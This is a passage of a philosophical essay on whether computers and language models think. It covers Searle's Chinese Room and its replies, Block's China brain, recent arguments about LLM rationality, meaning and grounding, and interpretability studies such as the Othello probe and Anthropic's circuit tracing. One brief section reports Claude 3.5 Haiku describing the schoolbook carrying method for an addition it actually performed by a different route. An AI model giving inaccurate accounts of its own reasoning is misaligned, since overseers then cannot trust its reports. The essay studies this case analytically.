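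The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation in which the robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside it, following his rules and unaware of the destruction. He isn't guilty of killing anyone, although he carried out every step of the computation. If anyone is to blame, as step 5 requires, it must be whoever wrote the rules or sent the robot out. According to Porter and colleagues, those people are responsible only if they could reasonably have foreseen something like this.

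In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. Defenders of the reply say that if the speaker understands the story, the computer must too. Searle imagines replacing the computer with a huge set of water pipes, connected like the speaker's nerve cells, and a man who turns the taps according to the rules. The pipes produce answers in Chinese, but Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand the language. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states. He compares it to a computer simulation of a stomach, which can't digest pizza.

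The disagreement is about whether understanding is like digestion, which a computer can simulate without digesting anything. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but an artificial heart pumps blood, and a simulated chess player produces moves that can be played on a real board. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Functionalists think understanding meets this condition, and Searle disagrees. His water-pipe example mostly appeals to readers who already agree with him.

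A harder case for Searle goes back to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man called Otto has a disease that destroys his nerve cells one at a time, and surgeons replace each with a device that responds to the same signals in the same way. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn says, Otto would go on talking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. A defender can reply that the meaning might fade gradually. But Otto would still insist that he understood perfectly well, and it is unclear how anyone, including Otto, could find out that he was wrong.

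Searle also considers a robot that has a brain-simulating computer in its head and behaves just like a person. He agrees that we could not help crediting this robot with a mind if we knew nothing about how it worked. But he says we would stop once we learned that a formal program explained everything it did.

### The other-minds reply

One objection to Searle resembles Turing's answer to Jefferson. It holds that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves in the same way, we should say that it understands too. Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they have minds, not how we know they have them. He argues that what we attribute can't be just computation and output, because those can exist without the mental state.

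Searle is right that evidence for a thing and the thing itself are different, but he must still explain why behaviour is good evidence in one case and not in the other. He says we credit apes and dogs with minds partly because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin made of much the same stuff as ours. This explanation would not help us judge visitors from another planet who spoke fluent Chinese and had no recognisable organs. Searle allows that Martians might have minds, but he gives no way of finding out whether they do.

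The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that evolution raises a further puzzle for Searle's argument. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so if a creature without understanding could do everything that we do, selection would not have favoured understanding. The puzzle is less damaging than it looks, because understanding may simply have been how brains happened to produce the behaviour, even if there were other ways.

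### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese and that passing Turing's test isn't enough to show that something has a mind. But they think his argument is bad, and they construct a parallel argument to show why.

In 1864, James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic at the time could have argued that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces are not sufficient for luminance. To support the last premise, the critic could have imagined a man in a dark room pumping a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory the man is producing electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black. The premise is false, though it sounds plausible. The man does produce waves of the same kind as light, but he moves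 the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them.

Churchland and Churchland think the premise about syntax and semantics could be false in the same way. They say Searle can't know that it's true, though they don't claim to know that it's false. They also say that the premise already carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion.

Searle answers that light and symbols aren't alike. Physicists could discover what electromagnetic waves do because waves have physical effects. Zeros and ones, considered just as symbols, only bring about the next step of the program, so nothing about them remains to be discovered. He regards the premise as a logical truth.

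If Searle's premise is a logical truth, though, the man in the room only illustrates it, and a functionalist who doesn't accept the premise has no reason to change their mind. The luminous room analogy is a good reason to distrust what seems obvious about an unfamiliar system, but not to think that computation produces meaning. Maxwell's equations connected electromagnetic waves with the behaviour of light, but nobody has an equally good theory connecting computation with understanding.

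### Biological naturalism

Searle's own account of the mind is called biological naturalism. He holds that brain processes cause mental states, which are themselves higher-level features of the brain. For example, angiotensin II makes certain cells in the hypothalamus fire, and the firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. He infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain. He compares this with an electric motor, which can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine only if it delivers as much power. Just as the motor need not burn petrol, a thinking machine need not contain nerve cells. Biological naturalism is therefore less strict than the view that only living brains think, although people often confuse the two.

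Biological naturalism is weak because Searle never says which of the brain's causal powers matter. Churchland and Churchland point out that brains can also smell bad when they rot, and that requiring this of an artificial mind would be like requiring an aircraft to lay eggs. They describe an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea that Carver Mead and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology built from electronic circuits. These respond to real light and sound, and their output is very similar to that of the natural organs, without any brain chemicals. They don't see or hear anything, because there is no brain to receive their signals, but they suggest that at least part of the brain's work doesn't depend on its chemistry. Until somebody can say which parts do, we can't use biological naturalism to determine whether any particular machine has a mind.

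### Block's population of China

Two years before Searle's paper, Block had published a similar case against functionalism. In his thought experiment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, every citizen of China gets a telephone and a list of numbers. When a citizen's phone rings, they call the people on their list, who then call the people on theirs. Nobody says anything, because only the pattern of calls matters. The organisers have drawn up the lists so that this pattern matches the firing of nerve cells in someone who is in pain. If pain is whatever plays the role of pain, as functionalism holds, the population of China should be in pain, in addition to anything individual citizens feel. Block thought this hard to believe.

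He was mainly interested in experience, whereas Searle started from understanding. He also argued against functionalism in general, not only against the view that the mind is a program. The idea of using a crowd was older. In a 1961 Russian story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

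A functionalist can accept the strange result that the population is in pain. Some say the parts have to be smaller than people, but it is hard to see why size should matter if organisation is all that counts. Cole reverses the story and imagines that each of his own nerve cells is conscious. The cells would find it absurd that together they understood English, since none of them does, but they would be wrong. Cole's story shows that the members of a system may be badly placed to judge what the whole can do, though it doesn't show that a crowd can feel pain.

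### How long the man would take

Daniel Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a story designed to make a conclusion feel obvious, and in 2013 he still called it fallacious and misleading. His complaint is partly about speed, since in his view a creature that can't work out what matters in its surroundings in time to act isn't intelligent, however complex it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, arguing that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

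A related problem is size. The rule book that readers easily picture is far too small to produce a conversation. As a rough comparison, a language model of the simplest design with 100 billion weights uses each weight about once to produce one word-piece, in one multiplication and one addition. That makes about 200 billion operations. A man who did one operation every second, without sleeping, would need about 6,300 years for each word-piece.

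The burnt-hamburger story and its question come to about fifty word-pieces, and a short answer adds a few more. At about 6,300 years per word-piece, the man would need roughly 350,000 years to answer that the customer didn't eat the hamburger, which is probably longer than our species has existed. Memorising the program would be no easier, since just reading out the weights at one a second would take about 3,200 years.

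Churchland and Churchland make a similar calculation for the brain. They estimate that a full simulation, with one person for each nerve cell and a child to run along each connection, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths.

These figures weaken the step from the man to the system. In the original story he seems to do nearly everything, so it is natural to ask him whether anyone in the room understands Chinese. In the enlarged version he does one multiplication at a time, and asking him is more like asking a single nerve cell. We also have no reliable intuition about what a process of that size can do, though losing the intuition that the system understands nothing isn't evidence that it understands something. The man himself would still understand no Chinese after 350,000 years of multiplying and adding. The figures don't refute the premise about syntax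 either, since a believer in strong AI has to say that a slow computer with the right program understands just as well as a fast one.

A defender of Turing could set aside Block's lookup table because it was impossible to build. But engineers run models with 100 billion weights every day. Only the version in which a man does the computation by hand is impossible, because he could never finish, and that limit is his rather than the model's.

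### Written rules and trained networks

Searle wrote the original story about programs like Schank's, in which people had written every rule. Engineers train a neural network instead of writing its rules, and any rules it has are spread over billions of weights. This changes the output. Schank's programs could produce a sentence or two about restaurants, which rarely surprised the people who built them, while large language models write page after page that is new to their makers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

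Churchland and Churchland argue that Searle's Chinese Room does not apply to neural networks. A network turns one long list of numbers into another, and handling symbols by rule is at most one of the skills it may learn. They also expected networks to succeed where written programs had failed, because networks work more like brains.

Searle first answered that a single machine can do, one step at a time, any computation that many units do at once, and that engineers usually ran networks on ordinary computers. The man in the room could therefore do the network's work as well. Searle then imagined a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of one unit in the network. With the right adjustments, the gym would give correct answers in Chinese, but nobody in it would understand them.

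In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland considers both of Searle's answers fallacious. In the gym argument, Searle infers something about the whole from facts about its parts. Churchland and Churchland object that no cell in a person's brain understands English, though the whole brain does. Copeland finds a different flaw in Searle's point about machines that work one step at a time. Searle himself warns that a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates. If so, a man who simulates a network may fail to understand Chinese even if the network understands it.

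Searle's point about single-step machines still seems correct, within its limits. A language model runs on digital chips that multiply and add, and one can specify every operation without mentioning what any word means. If written programs are "formal" in the sense that matters to Searle's argument, so are trained networks. Copeland's objection would be stronger for a network whose behaviour depended on something no digital computer can reproduce, but a language model's behaviour doesn't. So Searle's argument applies to networks about as well as to written rules, and so do the objections to it.

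Training makes one part of Searle's position harder to maintain. Searle wrote that any intentionality a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. This is easy to picture with a hand-written program, because Schank's team decided that a certain symbol stood for a restaurant. But nobody decided what the numbers in the middle of a trained network stand for. If some of them carry information about restaurants, training put it there, and engineers have to discover it afterwards. Searle could reply that the engineers are merely interpreting the numbers, or that the meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text. But the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state gets genuine content from the right history of selection or learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account would apparently let some machines have such content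 if they learned in the right way. On that view, a trained network has at least a better claim to understand than a hand-written program with the same behaviour.

Asking a language model whether it understands language doesn't help establish whether it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered in 2024 that it understood English words, but also that Searle's argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning. Training on what people have written could produce either answer, whether or not the model understood anything.

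### What follows for the no-thought claim

If Searle's argument succeeds, step 2 is true in one sense of "thinking", because processing symbols isn't by itself enough for understanding, however good the output is. The no-thought claim, that computers cannot think, is stronger. Its defenders need to add that a computer has nothing besides its program that could produce understanding. Searle believed this. He wrote that the idea of a computer giving off consciousness, as it gives off heat, was scientifically out of the question, but he also said that the Chinese Room wasn't meant to refute that idea. The no-thought claim therefore depends on a judgement about hardware, which is only as good as our knowledge of how brains produce minds.

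Even if Searle's argument succeeded, machines might still think in other senses of the word. The system in the room works out correct answers, and the robot that wrecks Tokyo may steer around obstacles. The argument supports step 3, that what doesn't think has no aims of its own, only if having a real aim requires understanding. Searle assumes this in his later dispute with Bostrom about dangerous machines.

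Even if Searle's argument fails, computers may still understand nothing. Churchland and Churchland rejected the argument but still expected machines that follow written rules to fall short of thought because of how they work. Without the argument, though, people who claim that computers can't think would lose their best reason for ruling out every computer in advance, whatever it does. They would have to say what understanding requires and then look inside particular machines to see whether they lack it.

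## Large language models: do they think?

Anyone who denies that language models think, without relying on Searle's Chinese Room, has to say what thinking requires and show that the models lack it. Several philosophers have recently tried, arguing that models aren't rational, that the words models produce have no meaning, or that nothing could learn what words mean from text alone. Other researchers have started to trace what happens inside a model while it works out an answer, which provides a kind of evidence that Searle and his early critics didn't have.

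The most common argument, that a language model is "just autocomplete on steroids", is weaker than any of these. In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) collect such remarks by journalists and researchers and call the mistake the "just an X" fallacy. A van Gogh painting is pigment in oil, but it is also a work of art. It doesn't help the sceptic to add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed from the start that the model understands nothing.

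### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer a more careful argument:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion that ChatGPT does not think follows because, if it did think, it would have to be both rational and not rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out the definitions used in this argument in *How LLMs Might Think*. A thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with.

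In support of premise 1, Stoljar and Zhang imagine a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to assume that it isn't a thinker than that it is a wildly irrational one. The premise allows for ordinary human error because it requires only that thinkers get things right by and large.

Premise 2 comes from how models learn. A model's evidence is about which words tend to follow which. If it learns that "Paris" usually follows "The capital of France is" and concludes that Paris is the capital of France, it confuses a fact about words with a fact about a city. It would make the same mistake in every inference about the world. Stoljar and Zhang allow that the model's conclusions might be about words too. Its inferences could then be correct, but it would be thinking about pieces of text at best.

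One objection to Premise 2 is that most people also learned from text or talk that Paris is the capital of France, and nobody thinks they confuse words with cities. Stoljar and Zhang can answer that people understand the sentences they read, so their evidence is what the sentences say. That seems right, but then the premise already assumes that a model doesn't understand its training text. The argument from rationality therefore needs another argument about meaning.

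Gottlieb and colleagues attack premise 1 instead. They argue that a bad inference is still an inference and that inferring is a form of thinking, so a model that reasoned badly all the time would still be thinking all the time. A maths teacher who finds a faulty inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Gottlieb and colleagues reach the same result on three different theories of inference. On one of them, a lioness who has learned that she can safely attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed makes an inference when she recognises such a case. She has still made a judgment if the sand is slightly too thin one morning and the giraffe kicks her in the head.

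This is convincing about single mistakes, but it only partly answers Stoljar and Zhang. The pupil and the lioness get many other things right, which is why we are sure that they are reasoning. If something never got anything right, we would have little reason to call what it did inference. So premise 1 may be false as a claim about what is possible and still be a sensible rule for deciding what counts as a thinker.

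### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that models have mental states that represent the world. They argue that a model moves from one state to the next only by association, rather than by reasoning. For example, somebody who hears "unscrupulous" and thinks of lawyers is thinking, but hasn't inferred anything.

They distinguish association from inference by asking what can break the link. A person who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick at the smell from then on, even after learning that someone had poisoned that plate. Extinction or counterconditioning removes an association, but argument doesn't. Extinction means meeting one thing many times without the other, and counterconditioning means attaching an opposite value to the link, for example through a punishment.

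They argue that further training on text is extinction. A toy model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously" until it has processed enough other text. Training on human ratings is counterconditioning, because low ratings for replies like "that's a stupid question" make the model stop producing them. Engineers can also make a model's choice of words more random, but this affects all its outputs at once, like an electrode in the brain, and reveals nothing about a particular link.

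Conversation is the difficult case. If a user writes that 1 goes to 3, 2 goes to 5 and 3 goes to 7, then asks about 4, a model will answer 9. It seems to have found a rule (double the number and add one) and applied it. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like association, but they point out that a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. If its beliefs are stored in its weights, nothing a user types can become one of its beliefs, and a thinker can't act for a reason it doesn't believe.

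On this account, the sentence "Baltimore is not in Texas" can change what a model writes next but can never be the model's reason for writing it. This is hard to accept, because a person with severe amnesia can follow a proof and be convinced by it even if it leaves no lasting trace in memory. The text of a conversation might serve a model in the same way, since the model uses it to produce every word that follows.

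Gottlieb and colleagues argue only that if models think, they do so by association. Even if that is right, it leaves open whether models think. If association is a form of thinking, proving that models can't reason would not prove that they can't think.

### Whether the outputs mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

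What a word means can depend on what the speaker intends. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks a small flying mammal is trapped there, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say her statement is false, even though the other meaning of "bat" would make it true, so the word must mean what she intended. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall only if the speaker means tall for his age. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because sounds and marks have no meaning of their own and a speaker has to follow one of many possible sets of conventions. The intentions don't have to be conscious or sophisticated. It is enough that Sita's concept of the flying mammal explains why she said "bat".

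To show that models lack even these modest intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe how models process text. A program cuts the text into pieces based on how often strings of letters occur, not what they mean, and gives each piece a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it refers to an animal or sports equipment. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, so it cannot detect that its numbers stand for language. If someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway. They say a model has no memories of either place and stores only which pieces of text go together.

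The point about "bat" is true only of the first stage of processing. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain that the model turns each piece into a long list of numbers, then repeatedly updates the list using the surrounding text. The list for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sport and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. So a model can distinguish the two kinds of bat internally. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that distinguishing two things isn't the same as referring to either, since any list of numbers could stand for anything. That is a fair reply, but it no longer relies on ambiguity. It raises the more general problem of how any internal state comes to be about something.

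Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why a model's outputs seem meaningful by comparing the model to an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence. A passer-by will automatically read the trail as if an English speaker had written it, although the ant has said nothing. They call this "ersatz" meaning, and they accept that people can learn a great deal by reading models' outputs in this way. But a model's output isn't a coincidence like the ant's sentence, since a model can answer a question and the ant could not answer one written in the sand.

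Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest a photocopier as a better comparison. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means something because Carson meant the original text, even though the copier has no intentions. A model's outputs might inherit meaning from the training text in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that training would have produced exactly the same model if English speakers had written the same sentences with completely different meanings. But the copier would also have made the same marks whatever Carson's words had meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the copy is meaningful. Their stronger objection is that a model, unlike a copier, writes new sentences that no author intended.

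The photocopier comparison gives little support to the view that models think. It shows only that outputs can have derived intentionality, and nobody believes that a copier understands *Silent Spring*. A model's outputs could be meaningful even if the model had no thoughts.

### Learning from text alone

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, contains a well-known version of the argument that text can't supply meaning. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk. Then the other islander writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or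 a stick, and Bender and Koller think it would have nothing useful to say.

As a prediction about behaviour, this now looks wrong. People have written so much about bears and sticks that a modern chatbot would probably give reasonable advice. But Bender and Koller were mainly making a claim about meaning. They define it as a relation between words and what a speaker wants to convey, which usually concerns something outside language, so someone who sees only the words sees only one side of that relation.

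Stevan Harnad, who proposed the robotic version of Turing's test, named the difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. Harnad argued that the senses must connect some words directly with things, and that definitions can then explain the rest. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

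Keller and Eisenmann note that many current models process images, audio or video as well as text. Whether this grounds the models' words raises the same dispute as Searle's robot, because a picture also reaches the model as numbers. But Harnad required a reliable connection between a symbol and the things it stands for, and a model that picks out horses in photographs has at least some of that.

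Other critics deny that a speaker needs direct contact with things to refer to them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whose argument Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss, use the example of Lucy. She reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it, and this false claim is all Lucy believes about Peano. She is still talking about Peano when she repeats the claim, because she got the name from people who used it for him. The words in a model's training text also have a history of use, so a model may refer to Peano in the same way.

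Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others did. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be referring to the emperor. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes the same objection to a related argument, and holds that ChatGPT lacks even a remote intention of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention must be very slight, since many speakers couldn't put it into words. They admit they can't prove that models have it, but they see no clear argument that models don't.

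Cappelen and Dever had earlier proposed a theory that doesn't require intention, in which a name refers to the main causal source of the information that a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the case of a name like Muhammad, which millions of people share. If most of the training text that uses the name is about a famous boxer, then under this theory a bank's chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, but less of one if the model uses context to tell different Muhammads apart, as it can with the two kinds of bat.

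According to another family of theories, a word's meaning lies in how it is used. Someone who accepts "A and B" whenever they accept both A and B, and who infers each of them from "A and B", seems to know what "and" means. Models mostly follow this pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit whose lamp lights only when two switches are on follows it too, yet the circuit isn't expressing a conjunction. But the circuit has only one pattern, while a model has a vast number that constrain one another. The word "and" connects sentences, for example, and some of those sentences are about horses, which are in turn connected to animals and legs. The more of these connections a system follows, the fewer interpretations of its words fit. A critic can still say that no amount of structure narrows the interpretations down to one without contact with the world.

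### The case for a full mind

Cappelen and Dever claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", as quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). On their view, ChatGPT believes, wants and wonders about things, which is a much stronger claim than that its outputs are meaningful.

Cappelen and Dever start from the ordinary observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers it. They argue that something that understands and answers a question normally also has beliefs about the subject and some aim in answering, so anyone who accepts the observation should accept that ChatGPT has beliefs and aims too. They say this argument doesn't presuppose functionalism.

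They also warn against inferring from a model's mistakes that it has no mind. Children make things up, ignore questions and cry because an imaginary friend told them to, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single silly answer as proof that a model has no mind, but it doesn't help show that the model has one.

The problem with the argument is its starting point, "It understood my question." This may mean only that the reply was suitable, which anyone can observe, but then it is unclear why beliefs and aims should follow. If it means that the model grasped what the words are about, it is no longer a simple observation. A related doubt concerns the impression of talking to someone, which Cappelen and Dever say soon disappears with the 1960s program ELIZA but remains with modern models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) answer in *Anthropomorphism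 in the age of Large Language Models* that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that models can't learn or understand causal relations. He holds that having a theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe and want, requires an understanding of causes. He concludes that models lack a theory of mind and so can't perform speech acts such as asserting something.

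Psychologists have tested whether language models can infer what a character believes. In a standard test for children, a character puts an object in one place, and somebody moves it while the character is away. The child has to say where the character will look. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many newly written problems of this kind as six-year-olds do. In another version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should believe the label. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but the older model GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the character had been fooled.

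That looks like memory of a familiar story rather than a grasp of belief. But other researchers found that many such errors came from the model's poor knowledge of transparent bags, and that stating that the character could see inside corrected many of them. These results are for models that are now several generations old. They suggest that the models could often keep track of a belief, and that a small change in wording could make them fail. Neither Tiehen's argument nor Cappelen and Dever's would lead one to expect this.

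Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, takes a position between the two. He separates competence at tasks, which models plainly have, from agency, and warns against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. This is sensible advice for anyone describing a product, but it leaves open what would count as evidence of a belief. Looking at what the model does internally helps answer that question.

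### An Othello board that nobody described

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on millions of computer-generated games of Othello, each written only as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5. Nobody told the model that there was a board, that two players took turns, or that pieces changed colour. It learned to continue a game with a legal move about 99.99 per cent of the time. It did almost as well when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four opening moves, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

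They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe got fewer than 2 per cent of squares wrong, compared with roughly a quarter when it read the numbers of an untrained model.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers so that they represented a black piece as white. The model's predictions mostly switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position.

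This is evidence about intentionality, because something in the model kept track of a board and guided what the model did, much as a player's picture of the board would. It also counts against the reason for premise 2 of the argument from rationality, because the model was trained only on sequences of symbols, yet its internal states corresponded to more than statistics about which symbol follows which. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), conclude more generally that there is "quite strong evidence" that language models represent the world. They find it much less clear whether these representations amount to beliefs and desires.

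Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves fixes the position of every piece, while a newspaper article leaves out most of what happened. A critic can also say that the model represents a pattern in the moves, which people see as a board. Cappelen and Dever believe that models have minds, but they don't think this kind of research can reveal a model's mental states. They would rather rely on ordinary observation of what it says.

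### Planning a rhyme

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jack Lindsey and colleagues built a readable approximation of the model from "features", each of which tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced how features affected one another, then turned features up or down in the original model to test whether they had understood the process correctly.

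When the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate step that was in neither the question nor the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye maintain, in discussing Jackson Heights, that a model stores nothing about places, and this result makes that claim harder to maintain.

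In the more surprising rhyming example, the researchers gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model continued with a line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it wrote the first word of the new line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

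This experiment bears on thinking in the sense of pursuing a goal, because the model found another way to rhyme when the researchers blocked the first. The goal lasted only one line and came from a user who wanted a couplet, so the experiment doesn't show that the model has aims of its own, which step 3 of the argument denies. But it does show that "predicting the next word" is a poor description of what the model had prepared for, since it already had a candidate for a word several places ahead.

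The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are the ones in which it worked. The readable approximation also leaves out some of what the original model does.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

The same study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. At school, most people learn to add from the right. To add 36 and 59, they add 6 and 9 to make 15, write down 5 and carry 1. Then they add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which gives 95.

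A model could have memorised the answer. There are 90 two-digit numbers and so 8,100 pairs of them, which is not many for a network with billions of weights. But the researchers found neither memorised sums nor the school method. The model used two paths at the same time:

- One path worked out roughly how big the answer was. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at something near 92.
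- The other path looked only at the last digits. It had learned that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Near the end, the model combined the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The rough path didn't need to be very accurate, because any estimate from 91 to 99 would have led to 95. The path for last digits needs to cover only 100 pairs of digits instead of 8,100 pairs of numbers.

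The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the model hadn't used it.

The addition is very strong evidence of thinking in Enfield's pocket-calculator sense, because the model computed an output from an input by a general method that nobody had programmed. The addition fits awkwardly into Gottlieb and colleagues' division between association and inference. The link from 6 and 9 to 5 looks like an association, but combining a last digit with a rough size to get the one number that satisfies both looks more like inference.

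The false explanation need not have been a lie, since lying would require the model to know how it had really found the answer. During training, the model learned to add because adding helped it predict text that contained sums. It learned separately how people explain addition, because the text also contained such explanations, and nothing forced those explanations to match the way the model added.

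People do something similar. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. Nobody concludes from this that they weren't thinking, so the mismatch isn't evidence that the model doesn't think. But it does mean we can't find out how a model thinks by asking it.

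### Puzzles and proofs

Reasoning models are language models trained further to write out intermediate steps before answering. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested several of them in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

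Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room to write more, and giving them the correct procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had not learned a general ability to reason.

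Some of the failures came from a flaw in the test. In one puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but the test still marked the models wrong for not finding one. Alex Lawsen pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he later said he meant as a joke.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi measured how much a model could write. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take 32,767. At about ten word-pieces per move, that solution would fill some 330,000 word-pieces, about five times the test's limit of about 64,000. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print all the moves, they could write one.

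This explains the largest puzzles but not the failure at ten discs, where the solution needs only about 10,000 word-pieces. Shojaee and colleagues report that one model typically made its first mistake there after around 100 moves. A small, constant error rate may partly explain this. A model that gets 99 per cent of moves right would complete five discs about 73 per cent of the time, and ten discs about once in 30,000 attempts. That would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model's ability was the same at both sizes. The calculation is too simple, since the model did better than this on five discs. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the same model failed at a river crossing that takes only 11 moves.

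The puzzles show that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures and that their performance varied by puzzle, but not that their reasoning was an illusion. Most people would also make a slip somewhere in a thousand moves, although a careful person with the procedure in front of them would probably notice and correct it.

Mathematics is a better test of whether a model can find an answer, rather than carry out a known method without slips. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, weeks after the Apple study appeared. The competition sets new problems each year, so a model can't have memorised the solutions, and the problems are hard even for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Anyone who holds that computers can't think, in the sense of reasoning to a correct answer, has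 to explain why producing a proof by predicting text isn't reasoning.

Someone who says that computers can't think can concede that they think in this sense and argue instead that they don't understand, which was Searle's concern anyway. This weakens the claim, because many people who say that computers can't think expect computers to fail at something as a result.

### Consciousness

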